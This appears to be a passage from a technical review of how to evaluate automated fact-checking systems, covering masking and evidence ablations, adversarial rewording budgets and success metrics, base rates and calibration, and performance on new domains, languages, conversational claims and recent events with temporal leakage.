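Entity masking replaces names with a placeholder, so that "Hong Kong" becomes "PLACE". If this narrows the performance gap between old and new posts, the classifier was probably relying on names. Masking can also remove information that a verifier needs, such as which country a claim is about, and it leaves other cues in place. Verhoeven and colleagues masked web addresses and publishers' references to themselves, then tested whether a model could still identify the publisher. Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights from a classifier's vocabulary, but the classifier still reached an F1 of 0.93 because the difference in house style was spread across too many words to delete.

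For systems that retrieve evidence, researchers can replace the retrieved passages with gold evidence and leave the verifier unchanged. Any gain estimates how much poor retrieval hurts performance. Usmanova and colleagues found gains of 14 to 22 points for two Llama models. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable commercial model, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It judged 51 correctly from the claim alone, 24 with retrieved passages and 55 with gold evidence.

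The claim-only result complicates Usmanova and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval is the bottleneck. With gold evidence, the model got only four more claims right than with no evidence, so most of the difference between retrieved and gold evidence comes from bad passages causing errors on claims the model could otherwise get right. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable, because a verifier that receives irrelevant passages and answers "not enough evidence" is following its instructions. Gold evidence also makes the verifier look better than it is in AVeriTeC, because no retriever would deliver anything as tidy as the annotators' questions and answers.

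### When an attack counts

In the remaining design, a researcher deliberately rewords a claim, misspells a word or adds a phrase, and checks whether the verdict changes. A fair comparison needs a fixed budget, which limits how much the attacker may alter the claim and how many attempts they get. If each rewording has a 5% chance of fooling a system, independently of the others, an attacker with 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, report that the field has no standard budget, so success rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

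An attack counts only if the researcher still knows the correct verdict for the altered claim. Suppose the original is the false claim that the United Kingdom has ten times as many immigrants as Italy. Rewording it as "Britain's immigrant population is ten times Italy's" is a valid attack, because the new claim is false for the same reason. "Britain has more immigrants than Italy" is true on the same figures, so a verifier that changes its verdict to "supported" is right, but a careless researcher would record a successful attack. Changing "ten times" to "nine times" alters the meaning, but the claim is still false, so it is usable as long as someone has checked the label.

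The most reliable check is to have people read the altered claims. In the FEVER 2.0 competition, some teams wrote claims to defeat other teams' systems. The organisers limited the number of claims so that people could check each one, according to *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019). *DeSePtion* (2020), which describes one of the entries, reports that annotators verified the labels and looked for claims that were ungrammatical or had the wrong evidence.

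Automatic checks take less work than manual ones. Researchers measure the similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited claims, or ask a language model whether the meaning has changed. Embeddings can miss a crucial detail, as they do in retrieval, and language models also miss small changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a model that checked edited texts noticed 24.1% of the changes to a claim's scope and 8.8% of the changes to its strength. Nobody had labelled the edited pairs by hand, so the figures measure only how often the model agreed with how the researchers built the pairs. The low rates are still a reason for caution, because changing "most years" to "every year" can make a true claim false.

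Once the labels are secure, the usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the attack}}.$$

Studies define attack success differently, so a reader has to check which definition a percentage uses. Suppose a system judges 160 of 200 claims correctly and an attack turns 40 of those verdicts wrong. Under one definition, the attack success rate is 40/160, or 25%. If the system also stays wrong on the 40 claims it had already misjudged, it is now wrong on 80 of 200, or 40%. Liu and colleagues list that share separately as the system fail rate. They define attack success more narrowly, as the share of targeted claims that receive the specific wrong verdict the attacker wanted.

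FEVER 2.0 scored attacks by potency, which is the competing systems' average error rate on a team's valid claims multiplied by the share of the team's claims that were valid. An attack with an 80% error rate and 50% valid claims scores 0.40, while one with a 60% error rate and 95% valid claims scores 0.57. A system also had to find complete evidence for its answer on a supported or refuted claim to count as correct. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that left systems' verdicts correct but reduced their scores to zero by stopping them from retrieving the evidence.

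### The size of a drop

Let $A_0$ be the accuracy before a change, $A_1$ the accuracy after it and $b$ the accuracy of always guessing the commoner label. Three measures are possible:

$$\text{absolute drop} = A_0 - A_1, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}, \qquad \text{skill lost} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0 - b}.$$

If guessing has an accuracy of $b$ = 0.50 and the system's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the absolute drop is 20 points and the relative drop is 25%. But the system's advantage over guessing falls from 30 points to 10, so it has lost two thirds of its skill.

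The formula for skill assumes the same baseline $b$ in both tests. In Verma's random split, always answering "real" would be right 54% of the time. In a split with different topics for training and testing, it would be right 88% of the time, because fewer of the test articles are fake. An accuracy of 90% would therefore be 36 percentage points above the baseline on the random split but only 2 points above it on the topic split. When the baselines differ, each test's own baseline should be subtracted from its accuracy before the results are compared.

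An average can also hide a group on which the system fails. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group $g$, such as a topic, language or publisher:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g.$$

If a classifier is right on 90% of 900 articles from large publishers and 50% of 100 articles from small ones, its overall accuracy is 86% and its worst-group accuracy is 50%. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that results on large publishers masked poor results on small ones in this way. Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small. With 20 groups of 25 claims and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the lowest observed accuracy would be about 64% on average, by chance alone.

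### When false posts are rare

Many test collections are about half false, but a moderator's stream of posts is mostly true. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 posts are false. A classifier has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the false posts) and 90% specificity (it passes 90% of the true ones). It flags 90 of the 100 false posts and 990 of the 9,900 true ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged posts, about 8%, are false. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $\pi$ of false posts, the precision of the flags is

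$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

The same classifier would have a precision of 90% on a test set in which half the items were false. If only 1% of items were false, it would need a specificity of about 99.1% for even half of its flags to be correct.

A new topic or period often brings a different share of false items, which can affect the results of robustness tests. In Verma's test on new topics, the share of fake articles fell from 46% to 12%, and the best word-count classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. When Verma removed real articles at random until the share was 46% again, F1 rose to 0.94. Verma attributes most of the original drop in F1 to the changed share and a badly placed threshold, the score above which the classifier labels an article fake.

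Verma's counts allow one more calculation. The classifier wrongly flagged about 0.6% of real articles in the random split and about 5.5% on the new topics. Combining each set of error rates with each share of fake articles gives these F1 scores:

| Error rates from | 46% fake | 12% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| New topics | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Fewer fake articles alone would have lowered the score by about two points, and the classifier's higher error rates alone by about five. Together they lowered it by 18, because the extra false alarms came from a much larger pool of real articles.

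ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so it doesn't depend on the share of false items. It stayed at 0.99 on the new topics because the classifier could still rank articles well, but about 30% of the classifier's flags were wrong. Reporting only the ROC-AUC would have hidden those errors.

### Confidence and abstention

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence. With $n_k$ of the $N$ verdicts in bin $k$, the expected calibration error is

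$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|.$$

Suppose a system gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. A low error doesn't make a system useful. If 70% of claims are false, a program that always answers "false, 70% confident" is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

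Calibration matters most when a system can abstain and pass a claim to a person. Abstaining is different from answering "not enough evidence", which is a verdict about the evidence and can be wrong. Raising the confidence threshold normally lowers the error rate among the claims the system answers, but it also lowers coverage, the share of claims that the system answers.

The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a wrong verdict costs $C_e$ and a referral to a person costs $C_a$, the system should answer only when its probability of being right, $p$, satisfies

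$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_e}.$$

Suppose a system makes 20 errors if it answers all 100 claims, and 6 if it answers only the 60 it is most confident about and refers the other 40. If each referral carries a penalty of 1 and each error a penalty of 10, answering everything gives a total penalty of 200, while referring 40 claims gives 60 + 40 = 100. If the penalty for an error is only 2, answering everything is better, with a total of 40 compared with 12 + 40 = 52.

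The rule fails if the system's confidence is inflated. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 90%. A system that is right only 70% of the time when it reports 91% confidence will still answer those claims, at an expected loss of 3 units each, compared with 1 for a referral. Changes of subject or style can inflate confidence in this way, so a threshold chosen on familiar claims needs testing on unfamiliar ones. Singh and Goyal's restyled articles, for instance, lowered accuracy without lowering confidence.

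### Sampling error and disputed labels

Some drops are only noise. For an accuracy $A$ measured on $n$ independent claims, the approximate 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 0.85 on 174 claims, the margin of error is 0.053, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.90. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims. Claude Opus 4.8's claim-only score of 81% on the 63 claims that Usmanova and colleagues gave it has a margin of about ten points.

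Two systems tested on the same claims can be compared more precisely by looking only at the claims that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Verma's two best classifiers differed in this way on 19 of 7,766 articles. One was right on 11 of them and the other on 8, which is no evidence that either is better. Usmanova and colleagues instead call a difference significant only if the two systems' 95% intervals don't overlap, a cautious rule that can miss real differences.

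Testing on more claims doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 apparent errors, and both models classed 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. The researchers therefore advise against trusting differences below about five points. Both reviewers were Claude models, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), so five points is a rule of thumb, and human reviewers might well have produced a different threshold.

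### The order of testing

An evaluator should start with the quick checks that could make the rest pointless: removing duplicates, calculating the score from always predicting the most common verdict, and running the claim-only and metadata-only baselines. Verma found that 19% of the test articles in an uncleaned random split of ISOT also appeared word for word in the training data. If the data pass these checks, the evaluator should calculate the sampling margin and have people recheck some labels. The ordinary score is worth recording only after that, separately for each verdict and alongside the score on gold evidence.

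The evaluator then tests the detector on later dates, new topics, new sources and other datasets, ideally changing one thing at a time. The prompt, model and threshold should be fixed beforehand and not adjusted after the evaluator sees the results. Good scores on held-out data from the training topics cannot replace these tests. A small transformer in Verma's study had an F1 above 0.99 on such data but 0.26 on new topics.

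Attacks can wait until after the natural changes, because checking altered claims by hand is expensive and a system that fails on ordinary new topics doesn't need an attacker. Last come calibration, abstention and precision at the share of false claims expected in use. The combination of results usually narrows down the fault:

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The claim-only model nearly matches the full system | The test rewards wording or memory, and the score says little about the use of evidence |
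| Gold evidence brings a large gain over both retrieved evidence and the claim alone | Retrieval is the weak part |
| Accuracy is low even with gold evidence | The verifier is weak or the labels are unreliable |
| Accuracy holds over time but falls on new sources | The model learned publishers' styles |
| Accuracy falls over time even with the same publishers and topics | The model relied on names or events from one period |
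| ROC-AUC holds but precision falls | The threshold no longer suits the new data, or false items have become rarer |
| Accuracy holds on new topics but falls on label-checked rewordings | Ordinary use may be safe, but someone who wants to mislead the system probably can |

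## Performance on unfamiliar subjects, languages and phrasing

Usmanova and colleagues ran nine systems on four collections of claims and found that a good score on one usually doesn't predict a good score on another. Besides AVeriTeC, they used SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER. SciFact has 1,409 expert-written claims about biomedical findings, to be checked against 5,183 research abstracts. ClimateCheck has 3,199 climate claims from social media, to be checked against 394,269 abstracts, and ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with passages from Wikipedia.

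The systems included simple word-count classifiers, fine-tuned transformers, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and two entries from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition: the winner, CTU AIC, and another called SANCTUARY. These are the macro-F1 scores for a selection:

| System | Uses evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
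| TF-IDF with logistic regression | No | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer (fine-tuned transformer) | No | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with BM25 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| CTU AIC | Yes | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

SANCTUARY was easily the best system on SciFact, but on ClimateCheck its reported score of 0.31 was slightly worse than guessing. The true drop may be smaller, because the paper also gives SANCTUARY's F1 for each of the three ClimateCheck verdicts, and those average 0.51, which is inconsistent with 0.31. Both figures are below the 0.59 scored by a classifier that only counts words, but unlike SANCTUARY, that classifier was trained on other ClimateCheck claims, which gave it an advantage.

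The test also doesn't show how much of the fall comes from the change of subject, because ClimateCheck's evidence collection is 76 times the size of SciFact's and its claims contain slang and hashtags. Climate claims within AVeriTeC would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but Usmanova and colleagues found only six, of which SANCTUARY got five right.

### Why the rankings change

Retrieval explains much of this. On SciFact, the first five documents retrieved by CTU AIC contained 73% of the gold evidence, compared with 65% for SANCTUARY and 22% for TF-IDF. Embeddings help there because they can match a claim that a drug "inhibits" a tumour to an abstract that uses the word "suppresses". On AVeriTeC, where web pages tend to use the same words as the claims, TF-IDF scored 13% and the other two less than 8%. Retrieval on AVeriTeC was also scored by similarity of wording, which may have favoured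 a method that matches words.

No system retrieved more than 12% of ClimateCheck's gold evidence in its first five documents. On average, a claim and its gold evidence had only 4.7% of their distinct words in common, compared with 8.7% on SciFact. For a post like "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", one search returned a paper about sea-surface temperature. But shared vocabulary isn't enough. ClimateFEVER had the highest overlap, 12.2%, yet no system's accuracy on it went much above 45%. Its claims often need two to five passages combined, and its evidence annotators agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.33).

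The ranking of the two competition systems also depends on the measure. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY gave the right verdict for 71% of claims and CTU AIC for 61%. But on an older version of the AVeriTeC score, which also requires evidence close to the annotators' own, CTU AIC scored 0.54 and SANCTUARY 0.22. The order was reversed on ClimateCheck, where CTU AIC was slightly ahead on verdicts but scored zero on the measure that includes evidence, while SANCTUARY scored 0.46. Usmanova and colleagues suspect that CTU AIC's way of indexing documents works for AVeriTeC's 33,000 documents but not for ClimateCheck's 394,000. A newsroom that has to publish its sources might therefore choose a different system than a newsroom that only wants to sort claims.

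### When evidence makes the verdict worse

Usmanova and colleagues gave the Llama models the same claims with and without retrieved evidence. Evidence raised the smaller model's accuracy from 31% to 53% on AVeriTeC but lowered it from 53% to 28% on ClimateCheck. The larger model gained 7 points on AVeriTeC and lost 19 on ClimateCheck.

This is probably because an irrelevant abstract leads the model to answer "not enough information" when a guess would often have been right. Guessing works unusually well on ClimateCheck because many of the verdicts can be predicted from the claim's wording. The best classifiers given only the claim beat random guessing by more than 26 points of macro-F1 on ClimateCheck, and by far less on the other collections.

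The harm to the smaller model is well supported, but the larger model's result is inconsistent in the same way as SANCTUARY's. The larger model's F1 scores for the individual verdicts imply that evidence raised its macro-F1 on ClimateCheck from 0.45 to 0.50.

Usmanova and colleagues see retrieval as the main bottleneck. This fits SciFact, where gold evidence would raise the larger Llama model from 47% to about 65%. It fits ClimateCheck less well, because adding the reported 15-point gain to the same model's 35% gives about 50%, still below the 54% it reached from the claim alone. Even with perfect retrieval, the verifier would still have trouble connecting a sarcastic post with a formal abstract.

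### Stronger models

The Llama models date from 2024, and the competition's limits on computing power constrained the other two systems, so these results don't measure the best systems of 2026. In the small test with Claude Opus 4.8, which is more informative about those systems, the model judged 38 of 55 ClimateCheck claims correctly without evidence, 33 with retrieved evidence and 39 with gold evidence. The loss from bad evidence is much smaller than for the Llama models, though with so few claims it could be partly chance. On AVeriTeC, retrieved evidence helped the Llama models but hurt Opus, probably because a model that already knows most of the answers has more correct judgments that a poor search can overturn.

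Usmanova and colleagues also let Opus request a second search when it wasn't ready to give a verdict. This raised the number of AVeriTeC claims it judged correctly from 24 to 30 out of 63, but lowered the number for ClimateCheck from 33 to 31.

### Why scores differ between languages

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, asked five language models to judge 61,514 professionally checked claims in 30 languages. The models had no search tool and could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". Accuracy covers only the claims that a model answered, so the last column multiplies it by the share answered:

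| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it answered | Correct, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% |

Saju and colleagues treat 50% accuracy as chance, which is too low a baseline. About half their claims come from an older collection, X-Fact. They counted partly false claims as false, and by that rule at least 62% of X-Fact's training claims are false. A program that always answered "false" would probably have scored higher than the two weakest models.

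GPT-3.5 was wrong on 49.9% of the Serbian claims it answered, 46% of the Arabic and 41.9% of the Polish, but only 17.1% of the German and 12.5% of the Dutch. Weaker language ability, scarcer evidence or harder claims could each cause such gaps. The amount of training text can't fully explain them, since there is far more text online in Arabic than in many of the other 29 languages.

The claims differed between languages because each country's fact-checkers choose their own subjects. GPT-3.5 made more errors on the economy and environment (37.1%) than on health (21.9%). It was also wrong on 41.2% of claims stated as facts and 21.3% of those expressed as opinions, and the other four models also made more errors on claims stated as facts. A model will therefore score worse in a language whose fact-checkers concentrate on economic figures, even if it reads that language perfectly. The error rate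 was 67.6% on Serbian claims from before 2019 that were stated as facts about the economy and environment, and 5.2% on German opinions about health from after 2019.

Saju and colleagues used a regression to account for several of these differences. The odds of a correct verdict on an Arabic claim were still only 0.43 times those on a similar English one. If the model were right about 70% of the English claims, it would be right about roughly 50% of the Arabic ones. The regression could adjust only for features the researchers recorded, which don't include how much of the model's training data was about the country concerned.

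A more direct approach is to change the language and keep the claim. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested two small models on 190 claims in each of four languages. Each claim came with the professional fact-check that had settled it, minus the sentences that gave away the verdict, so no language was short of evidence. Shah also had the Greek and Romanian claims machine-translated into English:

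| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation closed 71% of Llama's Greek-English gap and 52% of its Romanian-English gap. For Qwen, which supports more languages, it closed a little over a third of each. This is good evidence that language ability accounts for much of Llama's weakness in Greek and Romanian. The remaining gaps could come from translation errors or from the claims themselves.

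Shah calls these percentages accuracy, but they appear to show how often a model answered "refuted", the only answer counted as correct. A model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. Llama's 70.5% in German is 134 of 190 claims, but only 109 of the German claims were labelled refuted. The effect of translation is still meaningful because 161 of the Greek claims and 171 of the Romanian ones were refuted, but the comparison between German and the other languages is unreliable.

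*Hallucination to Truth*, a 2025 review, also reports that models often judged claims more accurately in English translation than in the original language, even when the sources were not in English.

The effect of scarce evidence is harder to isolate, because a retriever may fail to find evidence that exists. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that most models were worse at identifying an earlier fact-check of the same claim when the input was not in English. In *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025), which used the same claims in both languages, an approach with retrieval gave the best verdicts in each, so retrieval can still be worthwhile in a language with fewer resources, such as Telugu.

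Researchers can also control where claims come from. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) uses 100 statements from each of six world regions, half true and half false. The even split prevents a model that tends to answer "false" from scoring higher on regions where fact-checkers publish mostly debunkings.

### Conversational claims

People rarely write claims in the style of a dataset. In *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) rewrote FEVER's claims as remarks someone might make in a chat. "Kung Fu Panda was released in theaters in 2006" became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006."

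The researchers fine-tuned a language model on conversations about Wikipedia topics and had it write hundreds of versions of each claim. Programs then removed versions that copied the original, lost its names or changed its meaning, which left about 6%. The researchers kept up to three of the remaining versions of each claim, choosing those that were hardest to tell from real dialogue. People checked all the supported and refuted claims in the test set and rewrote fewer than 1% of them.

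One retriever, which searches Wikipedia, found the right document for 90.0% of the original claims but only 72.2% of the conversational versions. Filler such as "yeah" and "you know" was enough to cause failures. A search program may treat these words as part of the query and match them to irrelevant articles, such as those about songs called "Yeah!".

Some of the rewritten claims may have changed in meaning. When people judged a sample of them against the gold evidence, their verdicts matched the intended ones 82% of the time, compared with 96% for the original claims. The later manual check should have removed many of the bad examples from the test set, so changes in meaning probably don't account for most of the drop in recall.

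ClimateCheck suggests that informal language still makes retrieval harder in 2026, but it isn't a replication. Its posts aren't paired with formal versions, so it's unclear how many of the failures would disappear if the same claims were written in plain prose.

### What the remedies recover

Fine-tuning on labelled examples of the new kind of claim clearly improves accuracy. Longformer reached 62% accuracy on ClimateCheck after fine-tuning, compared with 54% for the much larger Llama 70B, which was given no examples or evidence. However, Longformer was trained on the claims alone, so it may have learned cues in their wording that won't help with later posts.

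Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *When Scale Meets Diversity*, measured how far the benefit carries. They trained XLM-R, a small multilingual transformer, on X-Fact claims in 13 languages with seven possible verdicts. In one version they adjusted the whole network, and in the other only its final layer:

| Macro-F1 on | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar languages and sources | 51.4 | 57.7 |
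| Familiar languages, new sources | 40.8 | 47.6 |
| New languages | 41.3 | 43.2 |

Full training therefore added 6 to 7 points in the familiar languages but only 2 in new ones. Training on a mixture of languages also wasn't enough by itself to ensure good performance in new ones. Another multilingual model, mT5, had the same training data and scored 47.6 on familiar material but 19.2 on new languages.

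Fine-tuning larger models sometimes lowered their scores on unfamiliar material. Shcharbakova and colleagues used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. With evidence supplied, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.3 points on familiar material and lost 3.3 on new languages. Mistral Nemo lost 4.0 points on new sources, while Qwen 2.5 improved on all three tests. None of these models scored above 17, which is barely better than guessing among seven verdicts, so the differences are only a reason to test for such losses. XLM-R's lead doesn't prove that small models are generally better fact-checkers, because much of the task is learning how fact-checkers distinguish verdicts such as "mostly false" and "partly true".

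Improving retrieval doesn't require labelled verdicts, and the easiest way to do it is to keep more documents. On SciFact, TF-IDF found 22% of the gold evidence in its first five documents and 81% in its first twenty, more than either competition system found in twenty. Most of the extra documents are irrelevant, though. On ClimateCheck, the same change raised the share of gold evidence TF-IDF found from 8% to only 21%. Queries that restate a post in scientific language might help more there, as long as the rewriting doesn't alter the claim.

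Training can also make a verifier rely more on its evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) presents REAL, a system trained on FEVER and tested on SciFact, Climate-FEVER and a collection of Covid claims. The test removes evidence in rounds, because a verdict based on the evidence should not hold without it. REAL's accuracy collapsed immediately on FEVER, as intended, and after about two rounds on the unfamiliar collections. The paper reports that the training did not reduce ordinary accuracy. But a verifier that relies more on its evidence also relies more on the retriever, which usually returns the wrong documents on material like ClimateCheck.

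## Performance on new events

A claim about something that happened this morning is harder to check than one about last year's unemployment figures. Few reliable pages describe the event yet, and reporters are still correcting those pages. No professional has published a fact-check that a retriever could find. If the event happened after a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, the model can rely only on search results.

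The best available verdict can also change while the claim stays the same. In April 2020 Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. It allowed them again on 27 May 2021, after the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use this case to explain the problem with testing on old claims. A model that judges the claim today may have been trained on text about later events, and a single accuracy score doesn't separate that advantage from good judgement about the evidence available in April 2020.

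Testing a system on old claims can overstate its accuracy because of leakage, the use of information that was not available when the claim was made. The language model may have learned the outcome from later news reports or the fact-check itself in its training data, or the retriever may return pages published after the claim. Filtering pages by date fixes only the retrieval problem. Choosing claims made after the model's training cutoff fixes the training problem, but the retriever can still return later pages if researchers run the test some months afterwards.

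### Why date filters leak

A search engine set to return only pages from before a claim can still let through later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date filters on 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Forecasting isn't fact-checking, but tests of both depend on the same filters. For 71% of the questions, Google's filter let through at least one page with later information that strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

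Some of the pages had changed since publication, such as a missile-test database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were unchanged but had newer material around them, such as a 2016 article with a link to a report of a launch in December 2023. One page said it was last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's date wouldn't have caught the problem. Omissions can also reveal an answer, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, which shows that there was none by 2024.

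El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped a language model forecast. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. These results come from 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so they don't measure how much leaks inflate performance on the average test.

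Leaks were more common for older questions. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for those from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change. A language model labelled the pages, and its labels exactly matched people's on 76% of the 134 pages that people also labelled.

### AVeriTeC with and without later evidence

Lu and Setiawan measured the effect on fact-checking by dating the evidence that AVeriTeC supplies with its claims. They looked for a date in each page's web address or publication metadata, and if they found neither, they used the date when an internet archive saved a copy. A copy saved before the claim proves that the page already existed, but a later copy doesn't show when the page first appeared. Of 5,565 pieces of evidence, 40% had a date on the page that the researchers trusted, 40% had only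 an archive date, and 19% had no date. Of the evidence with a trusted date, 19% was dated after the claim.

They then gave Qwen3-14B, a language model with no special training for the task, up to five pieces of evidence for each of 2,513 claims and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. In one condition they kept only evidence that they could show was available when the claim was made, and in the other they ignored dates.

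| Claims | Number | Accuracy, pre-claim evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No datable pre-claim evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some pre-claim evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

Hindsight explains only part of the overall gap of 6.3 points (calculated, like the others, before rounding). For more than half the claims, the strict condition left the model with no evidence, so the first row mostly shows the value of having any evidence. Lu and Setiawan therefore attribute 3.1 points to strict hindsight, which they call an upper bound because their filter also removed pages they couldn't date, some of which must have been available in time. When dates were ignored, only 7.7% of the evidence the model received was demonstrably later than the claim. Another 40% had only a late archive date,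 and 20% had no date.

However, the 3.1 points apply only to claims that had some early evidence. For the other claims, pages that appeared later and settled the claim also count as hindsight, and nobody knows how much of the 9.0 points came from such pages. Across the whole set, the effect of hindsight could be anything up to 6.3 points. The researchers also didn't check a sample of their dates by hand, and a page with an early publication date may have been edited later.

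The strict condition is closer to what a fact-checker faces when a claim first appears. Qwen was right 75.3% of the time with no evidence for any claim, so the early evidence that Lu and Setiawan could date added only about three percentage points. The gain was small largely because of missing dates. Lu and Setiawan can't say how often good evidence exists before a false claim spreads, which would limit what any system could do.

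Lu and Setiawan found no such gap on QuanTemp++, a collection of claims about numbers. Accuracy differed by only 0.05 points with and without the date filter, because 91% of the evidence passed the filter and 70% of the claims had identical evidence in both conditions. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the collection, had already used Google-style date limits in its searches and removed more than 150 fact-checking sites. The result therefore reflects how the evidence was collected and doesn't show that the model resists hindsight. The comparison may also miss some leaks, because Lu and Setiawan took most of the dates from web addresses and search results, so a page that changed after the claim would still count as earlier than it.

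### What a model remembers

To look for remembered outcomes, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence. They then masked the names and dates and repeated the test. If the model judged a claim by its content, they reasoned, its verdict should stay about the same. If it relied on remembering the event, it should do worse without the names. These counts follow from the rates they report:

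| Claims judged correctly | Names shown | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (819 claims) | 345 | 107 |
| Refuted (1,735 claims) | 1,468 | 1,626 |
| All (2,554 claims) | 1,813 | 1,733 |

When names were masked, recall for supported claims fell from 0.421 to 0.131, but accuracy fell only from 0.710 to 0.678. The model answered "refuted" much more often, so it judged about 238 fewer supported claims correctly and about 158 more refuted ones. Refuted claims are more than twice as common as supported ones, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have an accuracy of 0.679, and the model with masked names did no better. Macro-F1 shows the decline more clearly, falling from 0.640 to 0.502.

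This is good evidence that the model needs names to recognise true claims, but weaker evidence that it remembers outcomes. As in other masking tests, lost information may explain part of the drop. One example is the true claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19. The masking program mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the altered claim says that some place has developed a vaccine to fight somebody. Qwen's probability for "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00, which is reasonable because the altered claim makes no sense. A model can also use names as crude cues without remembering the event, as the older classifiers did when they associated "Hong Kong" with fake posts.

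Lu and Setiawan tried to rule out lost information as the explanation by repeating the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims were made. Its recall for supported claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 when they masked the names, so masking doesn't make every model more likely to judge claims false. But GPT-2-XL was less accurate than always answering "refuted", even with the names. A model that makes little use of the information in a claim loses little accuracy when some of it is removed, so a better control would be a model as capable as Qwen with an earlier training cutoff.

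Masking lowered Qwen's probability for "true" by 0.279 on supported claims but by only 0.089 on refuted ones, and a second recent model, phi-4, showed the same pattern. The researchers also argue that a general drift towards "false" would affect both kinds of claim equally. But Qwen already gave most of the refuted claims a low probability of being true, so that probability had less room to fall. Memory of outcomes probably explains part of the drop in recall, though the experiment doesn't establish how much.

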